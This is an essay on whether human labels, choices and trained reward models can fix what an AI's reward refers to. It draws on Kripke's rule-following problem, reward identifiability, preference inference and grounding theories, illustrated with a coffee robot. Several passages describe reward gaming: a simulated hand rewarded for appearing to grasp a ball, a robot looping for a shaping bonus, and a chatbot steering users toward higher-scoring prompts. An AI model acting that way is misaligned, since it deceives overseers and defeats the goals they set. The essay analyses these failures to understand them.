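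When asked how the theory handles changes of ontology, Kosoy answered that, under the theory, facts about computations are the correct ontology, and that it offers ways to translate objectives from other ontologies into this one. This claim is more plausible for some objectives than others. If the engineer cares about the owner's experience of drinking coffee, and if experiences are computations, she may be able to state her objective directly. But in Kosoy's example of the red and green rooms, it makes no difference where a computation runs, so an exact simulation of the owner enjoying a cup might satisfy the objective even if the real owner went without. A diamond isn't obviously a computation, so the designer of the diamond maximiser would have to specify which computations run in a universe that contains diamonds but not in one that only simulates them.

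## What human choices and labels can fix about a reward function

Instead of trying to describe coffee, the engineer could show the owner a thousand results of the robot's work and have him mark each one 1 or 0. He can recognize coffee by its taste, so his labels seem to supply the connection to the world that a formula lacks. But many reward functions fit any thousand labels, and it isn't obvious what makes one of them the function he had in mind.

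### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem for arithmetic in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5, because what you have always meant by "plus" is a function called quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

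Every sum you have done fits both plus and quus. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic accepts that your arithmetic and memory are perfect. He asks which fact about you made "plus" stand for addition. He concludes that if someone who knew everything about your past behaviour and thoughts couldn't find such a fact, there isn't one. You might say that you learned a general procedure, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic can reply that by "count" you meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for heaps of the sizes you have met. Kripke thought it was crazy to suggest that you meant quus, but also that something must make the suggestion false.

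The owner's labels raise the same problem. Suppose none of the thousand mugs held more than half a litre. Let $R$ be 1 for coffee and 0 for anything else, and let

$$R'(s) = \begin{cases} R(s) & \text{if the mug holds half a litre or less} \\ 1 - R(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both functions fit every label, but a robot that maximises $R'$ might bring its owner a litre of sand. If only 20 situations remain unlabelled, there are more than a million such rival functions, because those situations can be labelled with 1s and 0s in $2^{20}$ ways. Unlike Putnam's permutations, which left the utility of every outcome unchanged, these rivals change what the robot does.

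The obvious reply appeals to the owner's dispositions. He has never judged a litre of sand, but he would mark it 0 if he did, so he must have meant $R$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses several objections, including that people's dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are so long that a person would die before finishing reading them. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there. Paul Boghossian replied that it would still be the same kind of glass there, whereas anyone who could add those numbers would need a brain quite unlike a human one. The owner could perhaps judge every mug he will ever be offered, but not every long and complicated plan that a capable machine might carry out.

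The objection from error is more serious for the engineer. From across the room, the owner would mark cola as coffee. If "coffee" means whatever he would mark 1, then the cola is coffee and he hasn't made a mistake. The engineer could sensibly count only the labels he would give in good conditions, such as after tasting the drink. But she has to decide which conditions are good, and critics doubt that anyone can do that without already assuming which answers are correct. Kripke also objected that meaning concerns what someone should say, not what he is disposed to say.

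Another reply is that $R'$ is more complicated than $R$. Lewis applied his idea of natural properties to this case too, arguing that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and so a less eligible meaning. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean without first working out which hypothesis about themselves is simplest. For the engineer, simplicity has the same drawback as eligibility. It rules out the half-litre rule, but it may favour "dark liquid" over "coffee" if the owner never labelled any cola.

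In his own answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke stops looking for a fact about the individual. We can say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, and his mistakes aren't too bizarre. Similarly, other people would correct the owner if he called a jug of sand coffee. This seems a good description of how people keep their use of words consistent, which Wittgenstein thought they managed largely because they had similar training. But a whole community has also given only a finite number of answers, so the sceptic can ask what makes those answers fit one rule and not another. Shared training also doesn't cover every case, since two people who agree about all thousand mugs may disagree about whether a drink made from roasted barley is coffee.

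### Sums longer than the training examples

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's challenge to language models. They point out that other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgments. A robot trained on a file of labels is also limited to a fixed record.

In one experiment, small models were trained on 50,000 addition problems with numbers up to a certain length, then tested on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

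| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with digit columns marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

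The models had not been told the rule, but in another test, larger models that were told it also made many errors. The researchers gave them an explicit procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0% over the same range.

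The researchers also used 214 pairs of word problems with the same structure but different stories and numbers. A model had to write a formula for the first problem and then use that formula to solve the second. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their formulas. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas. It applied 181 of them correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers extended the scale of the quantities.

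These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may do much better. Kripke's argument doesn't predict any behaviour, so Barman and colleagues seem to misread it when they say the plus and quus problem predicts the collapse on longer sums. The sceptic could ask the same question about a model that added thousand-digit numbers perfectly. The failures may also have ordinary causes, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated difficulty representing long numbers from difficulty applying the procedure.

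The two rows for Qwen3-0.6B are better evidence for their view. Marking the columns didn't tell the model how to carry digits, but it greatly changed how the model extended what it had learned to longer sums. So the examples alone didn't determine how the model handled longer sums. Similarly, the design of the coffee robot's network would help determine what the robot does with a litre jug, whether or not the owner meant anything about litre jugs.

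### Different rewards, same behaviour

Researchers who study reward learning usually set the sceptic aside. They assume that the owner has a true reward function $R^*$ and ask how much of it someone could recover from unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function $f$. The engineer observes $f(R^*)$, so she can't distinguish $R^*$ from any other $R$ with $f(R) = f(R^*)$. She wants the reward function in order to compute something else, $g(R)$, such as the robot's best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

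$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. If the data are too ambiguous for her purpose, no cleverer algorithm will help, because anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data.

The best-known harmless change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and others introduced in 1999. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with 0 for states that end the task, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

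$$R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the coffee robot's task has three states: in the hall, in the kitchen, and coffee delivered. The robot starts in the hall and can go to the kitchen. From there it can go back to the hall or take coffee to its owner, which ends the task. It can also wait in either room. The true reward is 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for everything else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. To encourage the robot to enter the kitchen, the engineer could add a bonus of 0.3 each time it does so, or use a potential of 1.5 for the kitchen and 0 for the other two states.

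| Move | True reward | With the flat bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| Wait in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Kitchen to owner | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

With the flat bonus, delivering the coffee gives a return of $0.3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$. Walking in and out of the kitchen forever gives $0.3/(1 - 0.81) \approx 1.58$, so the owner never gets his coffee. With the potential, delivery gives $1.35 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, exactly as it does under the true reward, and walking in and out gives 0. The potential terms cancel along any route:

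$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's return changes by the same amount, which depends only on where the robot starts, so the best policy stays the best.

The last column is a terrible description of what the owner values, since it gives a negative number for bringing him coffee and a large positive one for walking into the kitchen. But nobody could discover this by watching an expert whose choices depend only on how the returns of the available actions compare. The engineer doesn't need to know it if she only wants a robot that delivers coffee.

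### A free constant for each prompt

Reward models for language models have a similar freedom, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores. Since judges compare responses to the same prompt $x$, the engineer can add a different constant $b(x)$ for each prompt without changing any prediction:

$$[r_\phi(x, y_1) + b(x)] - [r_\phi(x, y_2) + b(x)] = r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2)$$

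Suppose two answers to a question about coffee score 3 and 1, and two answers to a question about kettles score 2 and 0. For each question, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 0.88. If both kettle scores rise by 10, the prediction stays at 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores is potential shaping with a single step, where the prompt is the starting state, the response ends the task, and $b(x)$ is $-\Phi(x)$.

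The constants don't affect training as long as the language model can't influence which prompts it receives, because they raise its average reward by the same amount whatever it writes. They do affect comparisons between prompts. If a company has a person check every answer that scores below 5, that person will check all the answers about coffee and none about kettles. In a conversation, each reply also influences the next question, so a model rewarded for every reply could gain 10 points by getting people to ask about kettles.

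Adding a constant to the reward at each step is more dangerous than adding one for each prompt. If the engineer adds 0.2 to the true reward for every move in the three-state kitchen, delivering coffee gives a return of $0.2 + 0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.28$, while waiting in the hall forever gives $0.2/0.1 = 2$. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this constant, since it adds the same amount to both clips. The constant is harmless only if the robot can't choose how long the task lasts.

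### Separating goals from errors

So far we have assumed that the expert knows how to get what he wants, but the owner makes mistakes. He often drinks coffee at 11 at night and then complains that he can't sleep. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and failures of reasoning. A pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

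Any reward function at all can fit, because a planner could produce $\pi$ whatever its input. For the owner's choice between coffee and water at 11 at night, possible pairs include these:

| Value of coffee | Value of water | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the best option | Coffee |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the worst option | Coffee |
| 0 | 0 | Always picks coffee | Coffee |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the best option, except when habit is strong late at night | Coffee |

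Most people who knew the owner would choose the last pair, but his behaviour doesn't favour it. Watching him in more environments wouldn't help, because each pair can be extended to fit the new behaviour. Kripke's sceptic raises the same problem about systematic mistakes. If Smith says 19 + 19 is 28, she may have meant addition and forgotten to carry the 1, or she may be correctly applying a function that never carries.

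Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours the strange pairs. They measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short instruction, so adding that instruction to a program for any pair that fits the behaviour gives a program for the behaviour itself. This means no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pair with no goals and a planner that just produces the behaviour contains almost nothing else, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The pair that people find reasonable is likely to be more complex, because it also records which of the owner's actions were mistakes.

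Reversing the goals also adds only a few bits to the description. If we replace $R$ with $-R$ and have the planner reverse the sign of its input before doing anything else, the new pair predicts the same behaviour. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the view that the owner wants to sleep and sometimes fails over the view that he wants to lie awake and usually fails.

These arguments are partly informal. Someone could design a programming language in which the reasonable pair is a single symbol, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language, without an agreed definition of one. They still make a strong case that a general preference for simplicity isn't enough. They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, such as that people's complaints about their own behaviour usually reflect their goals. No record of behaviour could establish this assumption,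 since complaints are also behaviour. But people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share assumptions of this kind.

In practice, researchers always assume something about the planner, and the assumption may be wrong. They often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. If the owner drinks late coffee on 300 nights out of 365, a program that models his mistakes as random will infer that he prefers the coffee to sleep.

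### What a choice is evidence of

To learn from a choice, a program needs to know which options the person had and what each would have led to. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe many kinds of feedback in these terms. The person chooses $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A grounding function $\psi$ connects each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. If each option stands for one trajectory, the probability of a choice is

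$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Inverse reward design uses the same kind of formula for a designer's choice of a written reward function.

Suppose the owner switches the robot off as it approaches him with a mug of coffee. If $\psi$ maps "off" to the robot standing still and "on" to the robot delivering the coffee, the robot will infer that he probably doesn't want coffee. But he may have been on the phone and wanted the motor quiet. The robot could learn that only if the trajectories in its model included noise and $\psi$ mapped "off" to silence.

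The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had, especially when nobody lists them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* describes a trade-off in leaving the set of options implicit. The set can then include options that nobody could show the person one by one, but the robot may be mistaken about what it contains. Suppose the owner takes coffee from the cupboard, and the robot had thought it equally likely that he values only coffee or only tea, with the drink he values worth 1. With $\beta = 2$, his choice reduces the probability that he prefers tea to 0.12 if tea was available. If the tea was in a locked drawer, he could only take coffee, so his choice is no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.5.

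The grounding function $\psi$ connects the owner's choices to trajectories in the robot's model. Something else has to connect those trajectories to the kitchen, so $\psi$ alone doesn't connect the reward function to the world, although its name might suggest that it does.

Researchers also disagree about what people compare when they watch two short clips of a robot. The usual assumption is that they compare the total reward in each clip. W. Bradley Knox and co-authors have argued that people's preferences are better described in terms of regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. For a clip of $n$ steps in a deterministic environment,

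$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n V^*(s_n)\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$.

In the three-state kitchen with the true reward, $V^*$ is 0.9 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen. One clip shows the robot waiting in the hall for a step, and another shows it entering the kitchen. Neither clip contains any reward, so someone who compares total reward would have no preference. The regret is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ for waiting and $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$ for entering, so someone who compares regret would prefer the second clip. An owner who wants coffee probably would too, which is some evidence that people compare regret. But he might instead be comparing total reward and including the delivery he imagines will come next.

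Suppose the owner compares regret, but the engineer's software assumes that he compares total reward. With enough clips, and with the free constant set suitably, it will learn a reward of 0 for entering the kitchen and −0.09 for waiting in the hall. In general, it will learn

$$R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

This is potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$. The software misinterprets the owner's choices, but the robot still delivers the coffee, at least while the kitchen stays the same.

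### Separating features from values

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) concentrates on human evaluators' mistakes about what the machine has done. It uses the well-known example of a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball. Some of the people judging the videos thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the researchers had known what these people believed, they could have counted the approval as approval of grasping.

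In the formalism, a person has a set of features $\Omega$, such as "coffee in the mug" or "ball in the hand". The function $\lambda(\xi)$ gives the strength of each feature in a trajectory $\xi$, and $R_\Omega$ gives the value that the person places on each feature. The true value of the trajectory is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \lambda(\xi)_\omega\, R_\Omega(\omega)$$

The person sees only an observation $o$ and forms beliefs $\epsilon(o)$ about the features. His feedback is

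$$G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \epsilon(o)_\omega\, R_\Omega(\omega)$$

The same values appear in both formulas, so the engineer can work them out from the feedback and her knowledge of his beliefs, then apply them to what really happened.

Suppose the only features are coffee and cola. The owner watches a video of a dark drink, believes that coffee and cola are equally likely, and gives it 0.5. Then $0.5\,R_\Omega(\text{coffee}) + 0.5\,R_\Omega(\text{cola}) = 0.5$. Values of 1 and 0 fit this equation, but so do 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. A second video shows a cola bottle on the counter, so he thinks there is a 10% chance that the drink is coffee and gives it 0.1. The only values that fit both videos are 1 for coffee and 0 for cola. This method works even if the owner is unsure or wrong about what is in the mug, as long as his beliefs about the two videos differ and the engineer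 knows what they are.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. Ambiguity remains if some change to the values would alter the value of a possible trajectory without altering any of the feedback. No ambiguity remains if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of the beliefs that the observations produce. Lang and Forré call the model of the person's beliefs complete in this case.

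The weakness is that the engineer must already know the list of features, the function that finds them in trajectories, and the person's beliefs about each observation. A single feature called "goodness" could fit any feedback, but she would need to know the true values already to measure it in each trajectory. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by showing that another set of features works if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the person's own features could produce. They make a preliminary proposal to look for such features inside large trained models, but they haven't tested it. The formalism also assumes that the owner reports his values accurately once he has formed his beliefs, so it doesn't help when his choices misrepresent his values, as when he drinks coffee at 11 at night.

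### When the environment changes

A robot rarely stays in the environment that produced its data, so an ambiguity that was harmless there may cause harm elsewhere. Potential shaping is unusually safe because it preserves the best policy whatever the actions lead to, provided the discount factor stays the same. Suppose the engineer shapes the reward with $\gamma = 0.9$, using the potential of 1.5 for the kitchen, and later has the robot plan with $\gamma = 0.5$. Once in the kitchen, the robot can deliver the coffee for a return of −0.5 or wait forever for a return of $-0.15/0.5 = -0.3$, so it waits.

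Skalse and colleagues define another change, $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose when the robot carries a full mug upstairs, it delivers the coffee 80% of the time and spills it 20%. The true reward is 1 for delivery and 0 for a spill, an average of 0.8. A function that gives 0.5 for delivery and 2 for a spill has the same average, $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.8$. Watching an expert choose between actions can't reveal which function is correct, because both give every action the same expected reward.

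Then someone polishes the stairs, and the robot spills half of the full mugs. The true average reward for a full mug is now 0.5, so the robot should carry a half-full mug instead, which never spills and is worth 0.7. Under the other function, the average for a full mug has risen to 1.25, so the robot will keep carrying full mugs and spilling half of them. Watching an expert on both kinds of stairs would help, and so would asking the owner what he thinks of spills. The problem is worse for results that were impossible when the engineer collected the data, because their rewards could be anything.

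Rankings leave a similar gap. If the owner always ranks coffee above tea and tea above nothing, tea could be worth 0.5 or 0.9 on a scale where coffee is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. The exact value doesn't matter while the coffee machine works. But if the machine starts to fail 40% of the time, trying to make coffee is worth 0.6 on average, and the robot's better choice depends on whether tea is worth more than that.

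Mistaking regret for reward can also become harmful. Suppose the robot has learned a reward for each action in each room, and a second route to the kitchen, through the garden, takes one step longer. Heading for the kitchen door has a regret of 0 and taking the garden route has a regret of 0.09, so the robot has learned rewards of 0 and −0.09. If someone locks the kitchen door, a robot with the true reward would go through the garden, but this one would push at the locked door forever because pushing still has a learned reward of 0.

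The hardest of these ambiguities to remove is probably whether a choice reflects a goal or an error. Data from new environments can narrow down the others, but not this one. Its effects may also grow with the robot's abilities. A robot that only imitates its owner would make him coffee late in the day whether he wanted it or was making a mistake, but one that could plan his whole evening would act very differently depending on which explanation it used.

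Kripke's sceptic makes a different claim from these results. Skalse and colleagues ask which reward functions would remain after unlimited data of a certain kind, and the half-litre rule would not remain if the data included a direct label for every mug. The sceptic's rivals seem easier to deal with in practice, because the engineer could refute the half-litre rule with one label for a litre of sand, while even unlimited data about an expert's behaviour can fail to rule out potential shaping.

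But "unlimited data" includes the owner's answers about cases he has never considered. The mathematics assumes that he already has an $R^*$ that determines these answers, while the sceptic denies that anything about him determines them. Suppose he has labelled a thousand mugs, and the engineer now asks him about the drink made from roasted barley. If he has a definite $R^*$, his answer reports it and could be mistaken. If the sceptic is right, nothing he meant before makes either answer correct. The engineer would record the same 1 or 0 in both cases, but only in the first could she have a reason to think his answer was wrong.

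## What a trained reward model represents

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for coffee drinkers. It can't pay people to judge every answer, so it collects 50,000 of their comparisons, trains a reward model on them, and uses the model's scores to train the chatbot. One question asks which has more caffeine, a single espresso or a mug of filter coffee. It is usually the mug, because the mug holds so much more liquid, but many people believe the opposite. Suppose 70% of the raters preferred an answer that confidently named the espresso. A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would score the wrong answer above the right one by

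$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The score is wrong if it represents the quality of the answer, but right if it represents the raters' approval. It could also represent a surface feature that usually accompanied approval in the data, such as a confident tone. In that case, the score for the espresso answer would be right, and so would a high score for a confident answer that no rater would accept.

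### Labels for a network's parts

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning in themselves, not just to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words stand for. Harnad proposed tying symbols to sensory representations. Some would copy the shapes that objects project onto the sense organs, and others would record the features that distinguish one kind of object from another.

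A reward model that reads only text has no such representations. By Harnad's standard, its score has no meaning of its own, so it means whatever the company's staff take it to mean. They could change its label from "quality" to "predicted approval", and no fact about the network would make either label wrong.

A more systematic set of headings would not change this. In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) interpret the kind of network behind most language models. They assign a property to each position in a vector (a list of numbers inside the network) and interpret the network's parameters by how they preserve, replace or combine those properties. But the company's staff could label the same position "correct" or "sounds correct" without changing any score, just as renaming the coffee robot's variable would not change how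 its program runs.

Giunti and Garavaglia accept this limit on their own framework. They address only the formal interpretation of a network, which they separate from the questions of whether its states represent anything and what gives those states their content. They leave those two questions to other theories.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors instead of symbols. They doubt that sensors solve it. In their thought experiment, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network would richly link its word for coffee to the look of a cup and the movements of lifting one. But like a language model, it would still have learned only from records that people produced.

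They therefore distinguish several things that researchers call grounding. A word can be tied to sensory representations, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed it means, or to a database of facts. All of these tie one representation to another. Only referential grounding ties a representation to the thing it stands for, and they argue that Harnad's problem requires this kind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees on this point but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

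### Information and selection

For their own solution, Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to theories of how mental states get their content. Most of these theories, they think, combine two conditions:

1. The state carries information about something, through a causal chain that may be long and indirect.
2. The state is there because carrying that information helped, so that evolution, learning or training kept it.

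The first condition alone is too weak, because smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Evolution selected some neurons in the visual cortex to detect edges, so a neuron of this kind that fires when there is no edge is misrepresenting the scene.

Text seems able to meet the first condition, since the people who wrote it interacted with the world. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers gave language models some colour words paired with their numerical computer codes. GPT-3, trained only on text, then did well at producing codes for other colour words, so its arrangement of colour words must have resembled the arrangement of the colours. This is evidence about the information a model carries, but it doesn't show whether training selected the model's states for carrying that information.

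In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière base their case for the second condition mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If fine-tuning favours accurate answers, the states that survive it do so because they carry information about the world. But something has to judge accuracy during fine-tuning. If a reward model is the judge, the chatbot's states survive because they raise the score, and we still have to ask what the score tracks.

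The training rule for the reward model makes the problem clear. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which it scores the mug answer above the espresso answer, and let $P$ be the resulting probability that a rater prefers the mug. When a rater does prefer the mug, training increases $\Delta$ with a strength of

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta} \ln\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = 1 - P$$

With $\Delta = 2$, $P$ is 0.88 and the push is 0.12. If the rater prefers the espresso, the push is 0.88 in the opposite direction. Caffeine affects the push only through the rater's choice. Training therefore selected the reward model's states for predicting approval, and those states track quality only to the extent that the raters recognised it.

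A commenter on the post objected that the argument proves too much. A PID controller, a simple feedback device that can hold an oven at a set temperature, also has internal states that exist because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept that the controller represents something, since they don't claim that a system with grounded states has a mind or understands anything. But "represents" would then mean only that a state has a function it can fail to perform.

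They also say that a network's content might be partly "alien", because its training differs so much from human experience. The company's score might track some mixture of accuracy, tone and layout that nobody has a word for. "Quality", "approval" and "confident tone" would then all be wrong, although each might be a useful approximation.

### Who uses the score

Teleosemantics is the idea that a state's content depends on what the state was selected to do. The standard example is a frog that snaps at any small dark thing moving past. The frog's ancestors survived because these things were usually flies. This history seems to fit a signal that means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The philosopher Ruth Millikan chooses between these meanings by looking at what uses the signal. The frog's stomach benefits only if the thing is food, so on her account the signal means food, and a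 frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

This account gives a different result for the reward model than the training rule does. The chatbot's training process uses the score, and the company keeps that process because it improves the chatbot. If the company stays in business because the chatbot's answers about coffee are correct, the score's job is to indicate quality, and the 0.85 in favour of the espresso is a mistake. If it stays in business because customers like the answers, the score's job is to indicate approval, though perhaps the customers' approval rather than the raters'. Abram Demski, who wrote about the pointers problem, has recommended teleosemantics to alignment researchers, with optimisation taking the place of the natural selection that shaped the frog. That fits machine learning well, but a reward model has at least two optimisers, the training algorithm and the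 company, and they may select for different things.

The score may also be both an instruction and a description. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives the example of "gather the purple berries", which is an order to the parts that move a system's limbs and a hypothesis about food to the parts concerned with nutrition. Similarly, in training, the score functions as an instruction to make an answer more likely, while the company treats it as an estimate that an audit could correct.

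Petersen also observes that a machine's state is typically not enough to determine the content of its values. Teleosemantics explains why. Two reward models could have exactly the same weights even though the raters for one looked up every answer and the raters for the other guessed and happened to be right every time. The training rule would have selected one network for tracking checked answers and the other for tracking guesses. The two models' scores mean the same thing if content depends only on the information a network now carries, but they may not if history matters, and examining the weights would not reveal the difference.

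### Words borrowed from other people

Many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they use the word "elm". They got the word from their community, where someone can tell the difference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have defended a similar account of language models, whose words come from text by people who were already referring to things. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued more generally that theories which locate meaning partly outside the speaker can apply to AI systems.

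A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell, supports the opposite intuition. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages, then cuts the cable and replies itself. It has never seen a coconut, and it seems to mean nothing when it sends the signals for "coconut". A defender of borrowed reference could reply that the signals came from people who used them for coconuts, just as most people's word "uranium" came from others who had encountered uranium.

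On this view, the word "espresso" in an answer refers to espresso, whichever network wrote it. The view helps less with the reward model, because there is no public practice of using a score such as 1.9 to mean anything. The company could start one by publishing the scores under the heading "quality", but their meaning would then come from the heading.

The conclusion changes if the reward model writes its judgment in words. Some developers ask a language model to compare two answers and explain which is better. Suppose such a judge writes "The espresso answer is more accurate." If its words keep their public meaning, the sentence is about accuracy, and it is false even if every rater would agree with it. If the content of the judge's internal states depends on the labels that trained it, those states may represent approval. Both could be true, in which case the sentence would be about accuracy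 while the states that produced it represented approval.

### Scoring every word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues tested what reward models respond to by having ten public models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a piece of a word or another short string. The reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Those built on Google's Gemma 2 family of language models had vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and the rest, built on Meta's Llama 3 family, had about 128,000.

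Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first and also gave high scores to "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while many of the Llama model's lowest scores went to fragments of computer code.

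Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from a website where 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. A typical reward model and the users put two randomly chosen items in the same order nearly two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Two reward models give the same order more than three-quarters of the time. One model ranked "Sports bra" first. The users ranked the universe first, but its average rank among the models was 320th.

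These comparisons concern how accurate the scores are, not what they refer to. They show how far the scores depart from one group's preferences, which matters only if the scores are supposed to be about those preferences. The website's users weren't a representative sample, saw pictures, and were not the raters whose choices trained the models.

Other results from the study show how surface features affect scores. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of two or three tokens. The Gemma model that had given "LOVE" a score of 4.56 gave 9.05 to the same word between pairs of asterisks, which many programs display as bold type. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference implies that a rater would prefer the version with asterisks 99% of the time.

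Raters may well like bold type in a long answer, where it helps them find the main point. It probably doesn't help as much in a one-word answer. The model seems to have learned to reward bold type because it went along with approval, and then applied this where the connection probably fails.

The models' scores for words that name groups of people are more troubling. The website's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. In the search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers both to the question about the greatest thing and to one about the worst thing. A model that represented the group as bad should have scored the word low as an answer to the first question but high as an answer to the second. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words occur disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected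 examples in the training data. If so, the word itself lowers the score whatever the question, which fits the surface-feature reading better than either of the others.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the worst thing, eight of the ten models still showed this pattern after the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was. Nobody asked the raters to reward common words, so Christian and colleagues suspected that the preference came from the language models the reward models were built on.

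### What the base model leaves behind

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model, called the base model, and adjusting it until it predicts the raters' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of the base model survives. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 54 versions of a question, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the models were responding to what the words mean and not just how they look.

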